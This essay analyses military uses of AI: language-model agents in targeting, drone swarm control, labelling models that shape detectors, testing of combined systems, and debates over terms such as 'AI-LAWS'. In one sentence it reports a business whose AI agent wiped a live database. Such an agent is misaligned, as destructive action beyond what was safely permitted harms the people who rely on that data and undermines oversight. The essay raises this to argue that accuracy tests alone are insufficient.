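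Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an objection to these agents from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations per token, so it can't avoid hallucinating on tasks that need more. That is a serious limit for a model working alone, but an agent can hand a long calculation to an ordinary program. The argument therefore doesn't show which targeting tasks an agent would get wrong.

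A defence official quoted in the same article said that many offices are letting people build their own agents, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs an AI company, mentioned a business whose agent had wiped a live database. Accuracy tests alone would not prevent this, because the damage depends on what people have permitted an agent to do.

There is less public evidence about language models and drone swarms. Swarm Forge, another of the seven projects, pairs elite units with technology companies. The CDAO says that it took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days, but neither the timeline nor the January memo mentions a language model directing the drones. Also in January, the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn plain-language orders into instructions for groups of drones. Bloomberg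 reported in February that OpenAI was helping entrants translate spoken orders, but not choose targets. The contest is evidence that the Pentagon wants this capability, but not that a language model has directed a swarm in combat.

Suppose an officer says, "Send four drones to watch the bridge, and keep them north of the river." A language model turns the sentence into a message specifying the number of drones, the place, the task and the boundary. A planning program assigns the drones and their routes, autopilots fly them, and a detector on each drone looks for vehicles. The language model runs for a second or two and receives no images.

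Anyone who reports that a language model "controls" a swarm should therefore say at what level. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested language models on simulated and real robots at several levels of control, from direct motor commands to much more general instructions. The level also determines how much timing matters. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model could identify the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error hardly matters when a model sends drones to a bridge, but it would be far too large for steering a drone into a truck.

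### General models that help to build narrow ones

A general model can contribute heavily to a weapon's development without being part of the weapon. A drone manufacturer could ask a language model to write its tracking software, generate artificial pictures of tanks in snow and supervise the training of a detector. A large vision-language model could label the pictures. If a person needs 30 seconds per picture, labelling 10,000 of them takes about 83 hours, while the model could finish overnight. The finished drone would carry only a small detector and some ordinary code.

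Progress in general models is therefore relevant to forecasts about target recognition, even if drones never run those models. A forecaster who looked only at how slowly detectors improved before 2024, when people did most of the labelling and coding, could easily underestimate progress over the next few years. The forecaster would still need evidence that faster labelling and coding lead to better detectors in the field.

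Mistakes can pass from the labelling model to the detector in the same way. Training will mostly average out scattered errors in 5 per cent of the pictures, but if the model labels every combine harvester as a tank, the detector will learn to do the same. The usual test may not reveal this if the same model also labels the test pictures. Suppose those pictures show 90 tanks and 10 harvesters, and the detector raises an alarm for all 100. Its measured precision will be 100 per cent, although its true precision is 90 per cent.

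Having people label the test pictures independently would expose the error. If a detector passes a good test of this kind, the use of a language model in its development is no reason for further caution, because the test measures what the detector does regardless of how it was built.

### Small computers, separate parts and the whole system

Onboard computers limit how far the two kinds of system can be combined. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters in all. At one byte each, they need 671 gigabytes, more than ten times the 64 gigabytes of memory in the largest Jetson Orin, so a drone could use a model of that size only over a radio link.

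Smaller combined models do fit on a drone. A vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters needs only about 3 gigabytes at the same precision, though it would use far more power than a simple detector. Drone hardware therefore doesn't rule out general-purpose models, but it limits them to designs much weaker than frontier models. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes are poor evidence about a model a small fraction of its size, even if both take pictures and instructions.

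In a loosely joined system, testers can still examine the parts. They can measure the detector's recall, compare the language model's summaries with the original documents, and check whether the planning program respects boundaries. If something goes wrong, these tests help show which part failed. A single network that turns pictures into movement is harder to test in parts. A recognition test would not have predicted the failure that 华尔街见闻 reported in one RoboColiseum task, where a model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it until testers told it to hold the handles.

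Even where every part passes its own test, the whole can fail, because each part changes the conditions under which the next one works. Take a detector with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A language model reads the intelligence reports and sends the drone to an area where 5 per cent of the objects are tanks. The detector's precision there is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.83.

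If the language model sends the drone to the wrong village instead, where only 1 object in 1,000 is a tank, precision falls to about 8 per cent, even though the detector works as well as it did in its test. Information can also be lost when one part passes its output to another. A detector might mark something as a truck with a confidence of 0.55, and a language model might then write "a truck is parked behind the school". The officer who reads this can't see how uncertain the detection was.

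RoboColiseum gives some measurements of how much the parts depend on each other. With the full system, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions successfully 90 per cent of the time and took 32.5 minutes on average. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its aim, the same model succeeded 80 per cent of the time and took 58 minutes on average.

Combined systems therefore need tests of the whole, and these are expensive. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 missions, testers need about 300 missions in a row without a failure, since

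0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The January memo makes testing harder. It calls for the latest models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and for designs that let engineers replace components quickly. Swapping one language model for another changes the whole system, so testers would have to repeat the test, and finishing within 30 days would take ten successful missions a day. They could do that in simulation, but would struggle to with real drones over varied terrain. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

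### Electricity and the case for one term

If the parts affect each other this much, one term for all of them may be better than several. Scholars who study general-purpose technologies, which are technologies used throughout an economy, have a good argument for this. In 2018, for example, Michael Horowitz needed a term for the whole technology to ask which countries would gain most from it. He expected military advances to spread quickly if they stayed close to civilian AI, giving the first country to adopt them only a brief advantage.

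Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe develop the argument in "Engines of Power" (2023), using the history of electricity. They argue that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly, after long delays, and largely through gains in the wider economy. The advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Hickey cites one of their examples, electrified warships, which were faster and better at communicating and evading detection than ships without electricity. Historians who studied only electric weapons would have missed most of these improvements.

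Using AI to improve maintenance, supply planning and software development requires the same engineers, chips and data as using it to improve drones. A government deciding how many specialists to train, or assessing whether its industry can keep up with a rival's, therefore has good reason to ask about AI as a whole.

But a theory about national power can't predict whether a particular device will work. Even after electricity transformed navies, engineers had to test each torpedo. The theory also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Hickey applies it to foundation models because they are cheaper to move from one field to another than narrow models. Horowitz's expectation of rapid spread looks right for object detectors, which run on cheap chips, but is less certain for frontier models, because running many copies takes a data centre.

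People who want to stop saying "AI" use the electricity comparison too. Wood and colleagues quote Paul Scharre's description of AI as "a general-purpose enabling technology, like electricity", and conclude that people should judge particular systems instead of AI in general. Both sides' conclusions are reasonable, because a ministry can have a policy on electricity while a hospital still needs to know whether a particular defibrillator works.

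### "AI-LAWS", a term of middling width

In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper for the AI conference NeurIPS, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose the term "AI-LAWS" (AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems) for AI that contributes to lethal force. A system qualifies if it can't function without machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, "with or without human oversight".

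The definition used by Simmons-Edler and colleagues is almost the reverse of the one that the Geneva expert group adopted in 2026. It excludes Harpy, the Israeli weapon that homes in on radars, because Harpy's simple tracking is predictable. It includes Lavender, which recommended people as targets, even though an officer approved each attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list two military chatbots, Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese ChatBIT, beside Russia's Lancet attack drone.

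One advantage of the definition is that it still covers targeting software when a person hastily clicks to approve its output. It also suits systems that combine both kinds of AI, since a regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a model that reads orders and steers a drone is a detector or a language model. Like Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation by effect, it is based on what a system contributes to, not on how much computing power went into it.

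The name works less well, because most readers will take "lethal autonomous weapon" to mean a machine that fires by itself, and a chatbot that drafts options does not do that. A finding about escalation in chatbots could easily be repeated as a finding about "AI-LAWS", and then as one about the Lancet drone. One row of the paper's list of risks already groups a targeting model that was trained in forests and fails in the desert with commanders who accept faulty planning advice. In both cases nobody notices the failure in time, but training on more desert images would help only the targeting model.

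The paper's list of existing systems is also loose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues present its entries as meeting their criteria, but the heading covers systems with "unmanned or AI-centered capabilities", and the list includes Iran's Mohajer-6, which people fly by remote control.

The remedies they propose are more specific than the term they use. They would ban "AI generals", meaning systems, such as language models, that command human soldiers, and keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Neither ban would affect a detector on a drone. They also want international standards with separate benchmarks for each task and limits on how far performance may fall in new surroundings. A voluntary group of states would update the standards, because they think a fixed treaty would be too rigid. The term is most useful for deciding which systems need this scrutiny, but testers still need to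 know which kind of system they are testing.

### Rewriting a sentence about "military AI"

Wood and colleagues would replace "AI" wherever possible with more exact terms, such as "large language model" or "computer vision system", partly because the word "intelligence" leads people to expect abilities that many of these systems lack. An exact term takes two or three words, and using one would have prevented much of the confusion over Maven and Minab.

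The name of a technique is not enough to describe a combined system. "Computer vision system", for example, could mean a detector of less than 10 megabytes or a large model that reads road signs. Wood and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a system of another kind may contain a language model, which complicates matters. They also omit the circumstances of use from their survey to save space, although they think these usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible.

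A claim about performance should therefore name the task, the conditions, the evidence and the system, including any parts that affect the result. Sentences written this way are longer and go out of date sooner. The title of a budget or a resolution can still use the shorter term, because it isn't a claim about performance.

In the sentence "Military AI is too unreliable for combat", "military AI" could mean a detector, a chatbot or a missile with no machine learning. "Too unreliable" is also a judgement that needs its own argument, because it depends on what the alternative is and who suffers from the errors. A writer who was thinking of the best-known figures could instead say: "According to figures that Bloomberg published in February 2024, Project Maven's image-recognition software correctly identified tanks about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers, and the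 software's rate fell to about 30 per cent in snow. The figures do not include false alarms."
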